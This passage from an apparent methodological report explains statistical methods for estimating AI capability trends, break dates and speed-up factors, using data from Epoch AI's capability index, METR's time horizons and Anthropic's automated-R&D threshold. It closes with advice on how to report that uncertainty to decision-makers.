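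1. Fix the kink at a candidate date τ, fit the starting level and the two slopes, and record the sum of squared distances S(τ).
2. Compute LR(τ) = n × ln(S(τ)/S_min). Here n is 17 and S_min is 138, the sum for the best date, 8 April 2024.
3. Keep τ if LR(τ) is no larger than a critical value.

For a jump in a large sample, Eo and Morley show that LR at the true date is at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x/2))². The square arises because LR is the larger of two independent quantities, one from the dates before the break and one from the dates after it. The 90%, 95% and 99% critical values are 5.94, 7.35 and 10.59. The estimated date of a kink is roughly normal in large samples, so the ordinary chi-squared values apply, and the 90% value is only 2.71.

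| Candidate date | LR | Kept with the kink value (2.71)? | Kept with the jump value (5.94)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | 7.6 | No | No |
| 19 September 2023 | 3.7 | No | Yes |
| 29 February 2024 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 April 2024 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 May 2024 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 September 2024 | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 17 December 2024 | 4.6 | No | Yes |

With the kink value of 2.71, the 90% set runs from about November 2023 to September 2024. Epoch AI's bootstrap interval starts eight months earlier, in March 2023, and ends a month sooner. The 2.71 value assumes a large sample, but fitting four parameters to 17 points leaves only 13 degrees of freedom to estimate the noise. Correcting for this widens the set, which then runs from late September 2023 to early November 2024. With the jump value, the set runs from about June 2023 to at least December 2024.

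Neither critical value is safe for this problem, because Eo and Morley's assumptions exclude explanatory variables that trend over time, and the explanatory variable in a trend line is time itself. Eo and Morley also point out that Hansen's earlier version of the method, published in 2000, cannot use calendar time to define the break.

Simulation is a better source of critical values. Hidalgo and colleagues propose inverting a bootstrap test. For each candidate date, the analyst fits the line with the break fixed there, generates artificial datasets from the fitted line, and computes LR for that date in each one. The 90th percentile of these LR values is the date's critical value. Every simulation has a known break, so the method avoids the inconsistency that comes from resampling an estimated one. It is feasible with 17 points, but the artificial data must contain the right kind of noise.

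The analyst also has to choose between a kink and a jump. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved that if any estimator has to work without knowing which kind of break is present, its worst-case error shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of n. They also developed a test, with a bootstrap p-value, for whether the line is connected at the break, a problem Hansen had called difficult. The test would probably have little power on the ECI frontier, which has six points before the break and 11 after it.

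### Why the set can be wide or broken into pieces

Each date passes or fails its own test, so the dates that pass may not form a single interval. In one simulated example in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018), the estimated break is at observation 70, and the 95% set consists of observations 1 to 12 and 18 to 100. The set excludes only five observations, so the break could be almost anywhere, which an estimate of 70 with a margin on either side would not show.

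The set can also split when the data contain two different events. On the ECI, a kink in March 2022 would describe the steep climb to GPT-3.5 and the slower progress after it, not the acceleration of 2024. With the 99% jump value of 10.59, the set would include every date, including ones like this, because the straight line has an LR of only 9.2 and a kinked line never fits worse than a straight one.

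A wide set is often the honest answer. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, examined the interval that economists normally use, which Jushan Bai developed in 1997 and which adds a margin on each side of the estimated date. They found that it works only for large breaks. For a jump in the middle of a long series, a nominal 95% interval performs as follows:

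| Jump, in standard errors | Chance that a 5% test detects a break | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 94% |

The standard error here is that of the jump's estimated size when its date is known. Even for a jump that a test would nearly always detect, the interval misses the date 14% of the time. The ECI's change of slope is about three standard errors, which falls between the first two rows. These figures are for jumps, so they are only a rough guide to a change of slope.

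Elliott and Müller's alternative also inverts a test. For each candidate date, they allow a break there and test for a second break elsewhere. If the candidate date is wrong, the real break is still in the data and tends to show up as the second one. The test does not depend on the size of the break at the candidate date, so coverage is right for both small and large breaks.

The price is length. Eo and Morley compared the methods on simulated series with a jump of about one standard deviation of the noise. These are the results for nominal 95% sets:

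| Method | Coverage, 500 observations | Average length, 500 observations | Average length, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 97% | 14 | 18 |
| Bai's interval | 97% | 23 | 31 |
| Elliott and Müller | 95% | 43 | 69 |

*Generalized Laplace Inference in Multiple Change-Points Models* (2018) reports the same trade-off between coverage and length. Elliott and Müller's confidence sets for the break date had the most accurate coverage overall, but they were always much longer than those of the other methods.

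Harvey and Leybourne's *Improving the Length of Confidence Sets for the Date of a Break* (2016) extends Elliott and Müller's approach to a line over time whose level, slope or both can change, which is the closest match to an AI trend. In simulations with 150 observations and a fairly small break in the middle of the series, the 95% set contained 7% of all dates when errors were independent and 48% when every error carried over in full to the next observation.

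Errors on a capability frontier probably persist, at least in part. If a training run goes unusually well, later models build on it, so the frontier stays higher. The ECI calculations therefore make an optimistic assumption when they treat errors as independent. Harvey and Leybourne's smallest sample is also almost nine times as large as the frontier's 17 points, so an analyst using their method would need to simulate new critical values.

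Test inversion remains the usual approach in new work. *Confidence Sets for the Emergence, Collapse, and Recovery Dates of a Bubble* (2025) applies it to the dates of price bubbles, including the date when growth turns explosive. The paper points out that the coverage of a confidence set depends on the test's actual error rate, and its length depends on the test's power. Simulation can correct the error rate, but only more data or less noise can improve the power much.

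### Simulating from a fitted model

The naive bootstrap fails for a maximum because it reuses the few highest observations. A parametric bootstrap avoids this by drawing from a fitted distribution. The passenger whose longest wait was 18.6 minutes could assume that waits are uniformly distributed and draw sets of ten new waits between 0 and 18.6. Almost every set has a new longest wait, which falls below 18.6 much as 18.6 falls below the true limit.

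The longest simulated wait is below 69.2% of the simulated limit in 2.5% of draws and above 99.7% of it in another 2.5%. If the passenger's longest real wait relates to the real limit in the same way, the limit lies between 18.7 minutes (18.6/0.997) and 26.9 minutes (18.6/0.692). This interval has exactly 95% coverage, whereas the naive percentile interval has 0% coverage. The 95% figure depends entirely on the assumption that waits are uniform. Horowitz's general condition is that the analyst must know the distribution apart from a few numbers, and the distribution must change continuously with those numbers.

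The smoothed bootstrap assumes less. Seijo and Sen use it for the date of a jump:

1. Fit the level before the jump, the level after it and the date.
2. Fit a smooth density curve to the observed release dates, and draw n new dates from it.
3. Give each new date the fitted level for its side of the jump, plus a random one of the original distances from the fit.
4. Estimate the jump date again from the artificial data, and repeat.

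The smooth curve matters because the few models nearest the jump determine the estimate. The smoothed bootstrap draws new dates around the jump in each resample instead of reusing the observed ones.

Seijo and Sen found that this method improved coverage without relying on wider intervals. In one of their simulations with 50 observations, the smoothed intervals were 18% shorter than the naive ones. The analyst has to choose how much to smooth, but that choice hardly affected the results in their tests.

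Bootstrap samples drawn from a fitted curve can still give invalid intervals if the curve has the wrong local shape. Sen and colleagues studied a decreasing density, which is usually estimated with a step function. Sampling from the step function failed as badly as sampling from the raw data, which surprised them because the step function is a proper density. Sampling from a smoothed version made the bootstrap consistent.

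Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, use a smoothed bootstrap that simulates data from a fitted model. The model doesn't exactly reproduce the original estimate, so they compare each simulated estimate with the value the model implies. Comparing it with the original estimate would add an error unrelated to sampling. Their method also outperformed the m out of n bootstrap, and the amount of smoothing was easier to choose than m.

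For the AI frontier, the simulation should generate every model and not just the 17 record-setters:

1. Fit a kinked line for the true frontier and a distribution for how far below it released models fall.
2. Draw 149 release dates from a smooth curve fitted to the real ones, and draw a true ability for each model.
3. Add noise of the size that Epoch AI's intervals imply for models of that period.
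4. Take the running maximum, search for the best kink again, and compare the result with the line that generated the data.

Unlike a resample, this simulation can produce a model better than GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. It also includes noisy scores and the winner's curse. The 149 models give a reasonable idea of how far typical models fall below the frontier, but much less information about the few that come close to it. The analyst should therefore repeat the simulation with several distributions for the gap below the frontier. If the interval for the slope changes a lot, the data cannot support a precise one.

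### A probability for every date

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each break date and size of change before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data gives a posterior probability for every date. The prior can include the possibility of no break, so the analysis also gives the probability that a break occurred at all, which a confidence set for the date does not.

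With vague priors and plenty of data, a Bayesian interval often resembles one from test inversion. Eo and Morley found that the two methods performed very similarly, but test inversion needed far less computing. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) takes an intermediate approach, turning the fit at each date into a weight that works like a posterior probability. Its confidence sets were always shorter on average than Elliott and Müller's.

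With 17 points, the priors matter a lot. A standard choice for the change in slope is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √g times the standard error of the estimated change. The evidence for a kink at date τ, relative to a straight line, is then

B(τ) = (1 + g)^7 / (1 + g × S(τ)/S₀)^7.5,

where S₀ is 237, the straight line's sum of squared distances. To allow for the unknown date, the analyst averages B(τ) over all the dates that the prior allows. The table gives rough results for the ECI, if every date in Epoch AI's search range is equally likely and a kink has a prior probability of 50%:

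| Typical change in slope expected beforehand | Evidence ratio for April 2024 | Evidence ratio averaged over all dates | Probability of a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 4 | 1.8 | about 65% |
| 10 points a year | 10 | 2.4 | about 70% |
| 75 points a year | 1.8 | 0.4 | about 30% |

A prior that allows enormous changes counts against a kink, even though it looks neutral, because it spreads its probability over changes that the data rule out and leaves little for the change of about seven points that Epoch AI estimated. In the middle row, averaging over the dates cuts the evidence ratio from 10 to 2.4, which is the Bayesian version of the penalty for searching. BIC, which doesn't adjust for the search, gave a ratio of 5.7.

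In the middle case, the 90% interval for the date runs from about spring 2023 to the start of 2025, assuming a kink exists. The prior on the date can move this interval almost anywhere. Someone sure that only reasoning models could have sped up progress might allow only dates between the releases of o1-mini and o1, from September to December 2024. The average evidence ratio would be about 2.6, so the data would support that theory as well as they support a kink at an unknown date. The posterior would then place the break at the end of 2024 with certainty, because the prior excluded every other date.

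The Bayesian approach is also the easiest way to include the errors in the scores. It treats each AI model's true ability as unknown. Every posterior draw contains an ability for every model, and the analyst computes the running maximum and the trend from these abilities. A model just below the frontier joins it in some draws, and the estimated ability of a model with a lucky score is pulled towards values that are plausible under the prior for its date.

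A straight line fitted to the six frontier points before April 2024, with more weight on the more precise scores, rises by 7.1 points a year. If the errors in the scores are independent, they alone give that slope a 90% interval from about 3 to 11 points a year. Epoch AI's published interval, which leaves out these errors, runs from 6 to 11.

### Upper limits and production frontiers

Extreme-value methods estimate an unknown upper limit from the highest observations. For independent draws from a distribution whose density is roughly flat near its limit, the gaps between the top observations are exponentially distributed. If D is the distance between the highest observation, M, and the fourth highest, the gap between M and the limit exceeds c × D with probability (1 + c)^(−3). Setting this probability to 5% gives c = 1.71, so M + 1.71 × D is an upper bound with 95% coverage.

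For Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, M is 153.99 and D is 3.66, so the bound is 160.3. If the density instead falls linearly to zero at the limit, the same calculation gives 168.2. If the distribution has no upper limit, there is no bound. Analysts normally estimate the shape of the tail from the data, but they can hardly distinguish between these cases with only a dozen or so top scores.

More fundamentally, AI models do not all come from the same distribution. A bus timetable has a fixed limit, but the best model anyone could have built in 2022 was far worse than the best in 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.48, above the first bound. The bound was not exactly wrong, because it described the limit in 2025, which had since moved. Using only recent models would reduce this problem but leave fewer observations near the top. Subtracting the trend first would help only if the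 analyst already knew the trend.

Economists estimate production frontiers, which give the most a firm can produce from its inputs. One estimator, the free disposal hull, takes the highest output of any firm that used the same inputs or less. If release date is the input and capability is the output, this estimator is the running maximum.

Simar and Wilson's bootstrap for such problems works like the smoothed bootstrap. It fits a smooth distribution to the firms' distances from the boundary, draws new distances, moves the firms accordingly and estimates the boundary again. This removes the spike at zero error, but the assumptions fit AI poorly:

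- Data envelopment analysis, the estimator for which Simar and Wilson developed the method, normally assumes diminishing returns. With time as the input, its boundary can bend only downwards, so it rules out an acceleration by construction.
- The basic methods assume exact measurements. An AI model with a lucky score would push out the boundary as if it were really better.
- Firms are supposed to be independent, whereas AI companies build each model on earlier ones.

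Training compute would be a more natural input than time, but companies often keep it secret. The useful part of this literature for AI is simulating distances from the frontier, which the simulation of 149 models already does.

### Methods that need few assumptions

Some recent methods give intervals without requiring the analyst to work out how an estimate's error behaves. One of them, the HulC, by Arun Kuchibhotla, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Larry Wasserman, needs neither resampling nor a known rate of convergence. The analyst splits the data into six random groups, computes the estimate in each, and reports the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the probability that all six fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, so the range covers the truth about 97% of the time.

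Splitting the 17 frontier points into six groups would leave about three points in each, too few to fit a kinked line, which has four parameters. Splitting all 149 models would give each group about 25, but only five of the 149 had come out by the time of GPT-3.5, so any one group would have a 40% chance of containing none of them. The method also fails for an upper limit, because each group's maximum is always too low, so the whole range is too.

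The HulC makes more sense for METR's tasks. Splitting the roughly 80 task families into six groups would leave about 13 in each, and the six resulting doubling times would give an interval without a bootstrap. But some groups would contain very few long tasks, so their horizon estimates for the newest models would be poor.

Universal inference, which Balakrishnan and Wasserman developed with Aaditya Ramdas, needs only a likelihood, a formula for how probable the data are under each possible truth. For a break date, the analyst fits a kinked line to half the data. On the other half, the analyst divides the likelihood of that line by the highest likelihood of any line with its kink at a candidate date. If the ratio is above 10, the analyst excludes that date from the 90% confidence set. The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true date at any sample size, even when the usual large-sample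 theory fails, as long as the assumed likelihood is correct.

Splitting the data reduces power. On all 17 ECI points, the best kinked line has a likelihood about 99 times that of the straight line. With half the points, the ratio would be about √99, or 10, even if the first half had identified the best line perfectly. That is barely enough to rule out a straight line, and kinked lines with the wrong date fit better than a straight line, so the 90% set would probably include almost every date.

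### The speed-up factor

The speed-up factor is the later slope divided by the earlier slope, so ordinary intervals for it can be unreliable when the earlier slope could be close to zero. Fieller's method handles this case, also by inverting a test. It keeps every factor f for which the test does not reject that (later slope) − f × (earlier slope) is zero.

The weighted line through the early scores implies an earlier slope of 7.1 points a year, with a standard error of 2.6. Epoch AI's later slope is 15.5, and its interval of 13 to 18 implies a standard error of about 1.5. If the two estimates are independent, Fieller's 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 5.4. Its lower end matches that of Epoch AI's published interval, 1.3 to 3.1, but its upper end is much higher because the noise in the early scores makes a lower earlier slope more plausible.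 If the interval for the earlier slope included zero, Fieller's interval would have no upper end.

This calculation still treats the break date as known. To allow for an unknown date, the analyst can build a 95% set of dates by test inversion, compute a 95% Fieller interval for the factor at each date, and report the full range. Each step misses the true value at most 5% of the time, so the range covers the true factor at least 90% of the time, though it tends to be too wide.

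### A method for each quantity

The table matches each quantity with a method that an analyst could apply to current frontier data.

| Quantity | Workable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the best released model | Hybrid interval for a selected winner | Needs the sizes and correlations of the score errors |
| Level of the best model anyone could have built | Simulation from a fitted model | Depends on the assumed distribution near the top |
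| Slope | Simulation of all models, with noisy scores | Treats releases as independent unless the analyst models the links between them |
| Date of a jump | Smoothed bootstrap | Assumes a jump, and Seijo and Sen tested it on no fewer than 50 observations |
| Date of a kink | Test inversion with simulated critical values | The set may span more than a year |
| Speed-up factor | Fieller's method at every date that the test keeps | The upper end can be very high or infinite |

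## How should progress rates and break dates be reported to decision-makers?

A valid interval is of little use to decision-makers who never see it or cannot tell which errors it covers. This matters most when a decision depends on the estimate, as with one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. Anthropic's estimated speed-up is so close to that threshold that reporting it as a single number, a range or a probability can change what readers conclude.

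### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns the automation of research and development (R&D). Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

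1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

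Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth a year, not 18-fold.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, search the logs for security threats and carry out unusually ambitious security research. If the public version of a risk report on such models leaves out important information, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report.

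Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that a constant overall pace of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

### Different conclusions from the same numbers

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

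METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not.

On 5 November, METR published its own assessment, which put the speed-up at 1.9 on AECI scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and at about two overall, with 1.3 or 3 still possible. Three further conclusions followed within five days:

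- Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

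Zinner points out that the two Anthropic statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. But the filing does not give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, so readers cannot check the forecast.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's estimate of about two with its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they call for a pause or slowdown in development.

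Their conclusion is much less certain than if the speed-up were known to be two. If AI causes 80% of any acceleration, an overall factor of 1.3 means a factor of 1.24 from AI, and an overall factor of 3 means 2.6 from AI. A factor of 1.24 would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The uncertainty grows when people derive other quantities from the speed-up. Cotra estimated how much more productive researchers must be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and AI research assistance mainly improves the methods. If both contributed equally to the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine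 times as much effective labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Under the same assumptions, speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 takes only 2.6 times as much labour, and a factor of 3 takes 25 times as much.

### A point estimate, an interval and a probability

The wording of a report can leave readers with quite different impressions of whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold:

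| Reported result | Likely impression |
|---|---|
| "1.9 times as fast" | Just below the threshold |
| "Less than 2 times as fast" | Below it, perhaps by a wide margin |
| "1.5 to 2.8 times as fast" | Could be on either side |
| "A 40 to 55% chance of more than 2" | About as likely as not to have crossed it |

The probability in the last row is a rough calculation from METR's interval, assuming the logarithm of the speed-up factor follows a bell curve. The chance of a factor above 2 is about 56% if the curve is centred on the middle of the interval, and about 40% if it is centred on 1.9 with the upper end of the interval at 2.8.

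This probability is no more reliable than the interval it comes from, which, as Brinsa notes, reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An overall probability requires weighting each of these analyses, and the weights are a matter of judgement.

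The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate. If the fastest three generations improved 20% faster than METR's average, METR's estimated ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6, and the chance of exceeding 2 would fall to roughly 12 to 16%. The stretch that looks fastest probably also benefited from luck (the winner's curse), which sets the bar somewhat too high, although requiring three generations limits the effect.

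Decision-makers can use the probability that progress has really doubled to judge whether precautions are worth their cost, which they cannot do with the figure "1.9" alone. Suppose that this probability is p, and that precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L if progress has doubled. Precautions are then worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C. The loss must be more than about 2.2 times the cost if p is 45%, and more than about 6.7 times the cost if p is 15%.

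### How much time is left

A doubling time means little to most people, but they can plan around the number of months until AI reaches some level. Take a rise in METR's 50% time horizon from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, so the lead time is 3.4 times the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
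| 107 days | Fast end of METR's interval for models since 2023 | 12 |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | METR's estimate of November 2026 | 12 |
| 131 days | METR's central estimate for models since 2023 | 15 |
| 161 days | Slow end of that interval | 18 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025 | 24 |

If a government needs 18 months to set up a testing programme, it will finish six months early at the slowest of these rates and six months late at the fastest.

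The starting level can matter as much as the rate. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of that model, estimated 87 hours by extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. From 87 hours, only 0.94 doublings remain, which would take 3.4 months at the fast rate and 6.6 at the original one. A lead time should therefore include the uncertainty in the current horizon, which is greatest for the newest models.

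Reports to decision-makers should also explain the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible causes of the apparent jump with Mythos Preview. If the cause was a one-off gain, such as a larger training run, progress would return to its old pace. It would stay fast if AI had learned general skills that make further progress easier, or had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. These causes all fit the data available in spring 2026 but imply very different lead times.

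### What other fields have learned

Economists and climate scientists have had to report uncertain trends to governments for much longer than AI researchers have. The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that the evidence cannot support "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In 2010 it predicted that a major health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range.

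Manski recommends starting with the range that follows from assumptions most people accept, and then showing how stronger assumptions narrow it. For Anthropic's speed-up, the first range would be 1.1 to 2.9, which covers METR's different analyses. Anyone who accepts METR's main analysis can narrow the range to 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can then see how much of the precision comes from assumptions.

In a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues used five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty damages trust. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the decline came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while numerical ranges did little harm. The experiments did not measure decisions, so they do not show whether officials act more wisely when they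 see a range.

Words for probability need defined numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" for a range that includes 45%. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers still interpreted such terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers next to the words helped. When an AI evaluator calls an acceleration "likely", adding the percentage in brackets would reduce the ambiguity.

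Graphing uncertainty isn't always enough. Since 1996 the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands that widen over time. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them because they conveyed little useful information and the public paid them little attention. He preferred scenarios that show what would happen under different conditions. A report could present the lead times above in the same way, with one scenario in which the recent pace continues and another in which it falls back.

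There is precedent for reporting a break date as a range. In a 2001 review of methods for dating structural change, Hansen found strong evidence of a break in the productivity of US manufacturing workers sometime between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. The range for the 1990s break spanned several years even though the series had more than 600 monthly observations.

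Climate scientists have also reported what their data could not detect. In 2024, Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues searched global temperatures for a recent acceleration in warming and found little evidence of one. They calculated that the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their method to detect it, so their result did not rule out a smaller acceleration. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf later subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the same kind of data and did find an acceleration. Without this reduction in noise, confirming it would have taken more years of data.

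AI benchmarks could benefit from the same two steps. The ECI's estimated acceleration of 85% is barely significant at the 5% level in a test that allows for the search over dates, so the test would probably have missed a 30% acceleration. Scoring the early models more precisely might settle the question sooner than waiting for new models.

### Six rules for reporting

**Reports should state what the analyst resampled and what stayed fixed.** METR's time horizon intervals reflect the choice of tasks, Epoch AI's reflect the choice of models, and METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up reflects noise in the scores. Readers who see only "95% interval" may assume that the widths are comparable. A sentence such as "This range reflects which tasks were in the test, but not errors in the human working times" can prevent this. A 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation by the US National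 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between an AI model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of questions that they represent.

Reports should give a set of plausible break dates. If a report gives a single day, such as 8 April 2024, readers may look for an event that week and call it the cause. Dates from about September 2023 to November 2024 fit the ECI data reasonably well. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini all came out in that period, so the break date alone cannot show which of them mattered. If the plausible dates fall into separate periods, the report should list each period.

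**A report should give the speed-up for several break dates and curve shapes.** Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview did this and reported factors from 1.86 to 4.28. At least one break date should leave a final segment of about a year. The report should also include a smooth curve, which has no break date for the analyst to choose.

Analysts should report sampling error separately from the effects of modelling choices. More test tasks will narrow an interval that reflects noisy scores, but they will not settle which companies to include. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it adds other developers' models. A funder who sees both figures can tell that paying for more tests would not close that gap, but could not tell this from a single merged range.

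Analysts should report break dates together with the strength of the evidence that a break occurred at all. They can give a p-value from a test that accounts for the search over possible dates, or the probability that there was no break, along with the prior used to calculate it. They should also report the smallest change the data could have detected, so that readers don't mistake a failure to find an acceleration for evidence of a steady pace.

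The report should present the observed maximum as a lower bound on the frontier and estimate the upper end separately. A naive percentile interval always uses the observed maximum as its upper limit, and in Epoch AI's December 2025 data it would have ended below GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Companies often use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and regulators need to know about those too.

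### Epoch AI's finding in about 100 words

Following these rules, the April 2024 result could read like this:

> On Epoch AI's capability index, the best AI models probably began to improve faster around April 2024, though any date from spring 2023 to the end of 2024 is plausible. Progress after the change was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5. If a change had even odds before seeing the data, there is still roughly a 30% chance that the pace never changed. A gradual acceleration fits the data almost as well as a sudden one. These estimates are based on 17 record-setting models, only six of them released before April 2024, and assume that the errors in their scores are independent.

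The range for the speed-up is wider than Epoch AI's published interval of 1.3 to 3.1 because it includes noise in the early scores. The dates and the 30% come from the Bayesian calculation. The 30% depends on the prior, so the statement includes that assumption. Epoch AI could improve these rough figures by simulating the whole process, from model releases to the search for a break.

A technical appendix should cover the remaining details: the number of candidate dates, the treatment of unreleased models, the random draws and the code.

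### Headlines, delay and the cost of waiting

Most people will never read a 100-word statement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's assessment in one line, saying that Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. This is a fair summary of METR's overall judgement, and "around" conveys the uncertainty better than a decimal place would. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) used the more precise figure in its headline but mentioned the substantial uncertainty in the line below.

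A headline can be both short and accurate, such as "AI progress probably sped up around 2024, to nearly twice its earlier pace" for Epoch AI's finding. The range can go in the next sentence, and experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest including it would reduce readers' trust only slightly.

A more serious concern is that companies and governments can use wide ranges as an excuse to wait. Suppose Anthropic had decided to act only once the whole 95% interval was above 2. With an interval shaped like METR's, the estimate would have needed to reach about 2.5. A company whose progress had exactly doubled could stay below that threshold indefinitely and truthfully say that the evidence was inconclusive.

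The remedy is to agree in advance which probability triggers which action. A 20% chance of having crossed the threshold might justify detailed logging and outside reviews, while delaying a model, which is more burdensome, might require 50% or more. Similarly, Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible.

Waiting for certainty also takes time that decision-makers may not have. Suppose the pace on an index like the ECI doubles from 15 points a year to 30. After three months, a new model would be only about 3.75 points above the old trend, roughly twice the standard error of a recent top score. By the time the acceleration became noticeable, AI would have made as much progress as it previously made in six months. Zinner points out that the research behind those scores was done even earlier. Anthropic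 acknowledged in its November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Faster indicators exist, but they are less reliable. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and personal productivity is not the same as the pace of AI progress. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

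Decision-makers may still have to act on such indicators before the benchmark trend is clear. Analysts can publish an early estimate with a wide range and a date for the next update. If they also state which results would raise or lower the estimate, decision-makers will see a later revision as a normal response to new data rather than an admission of error.
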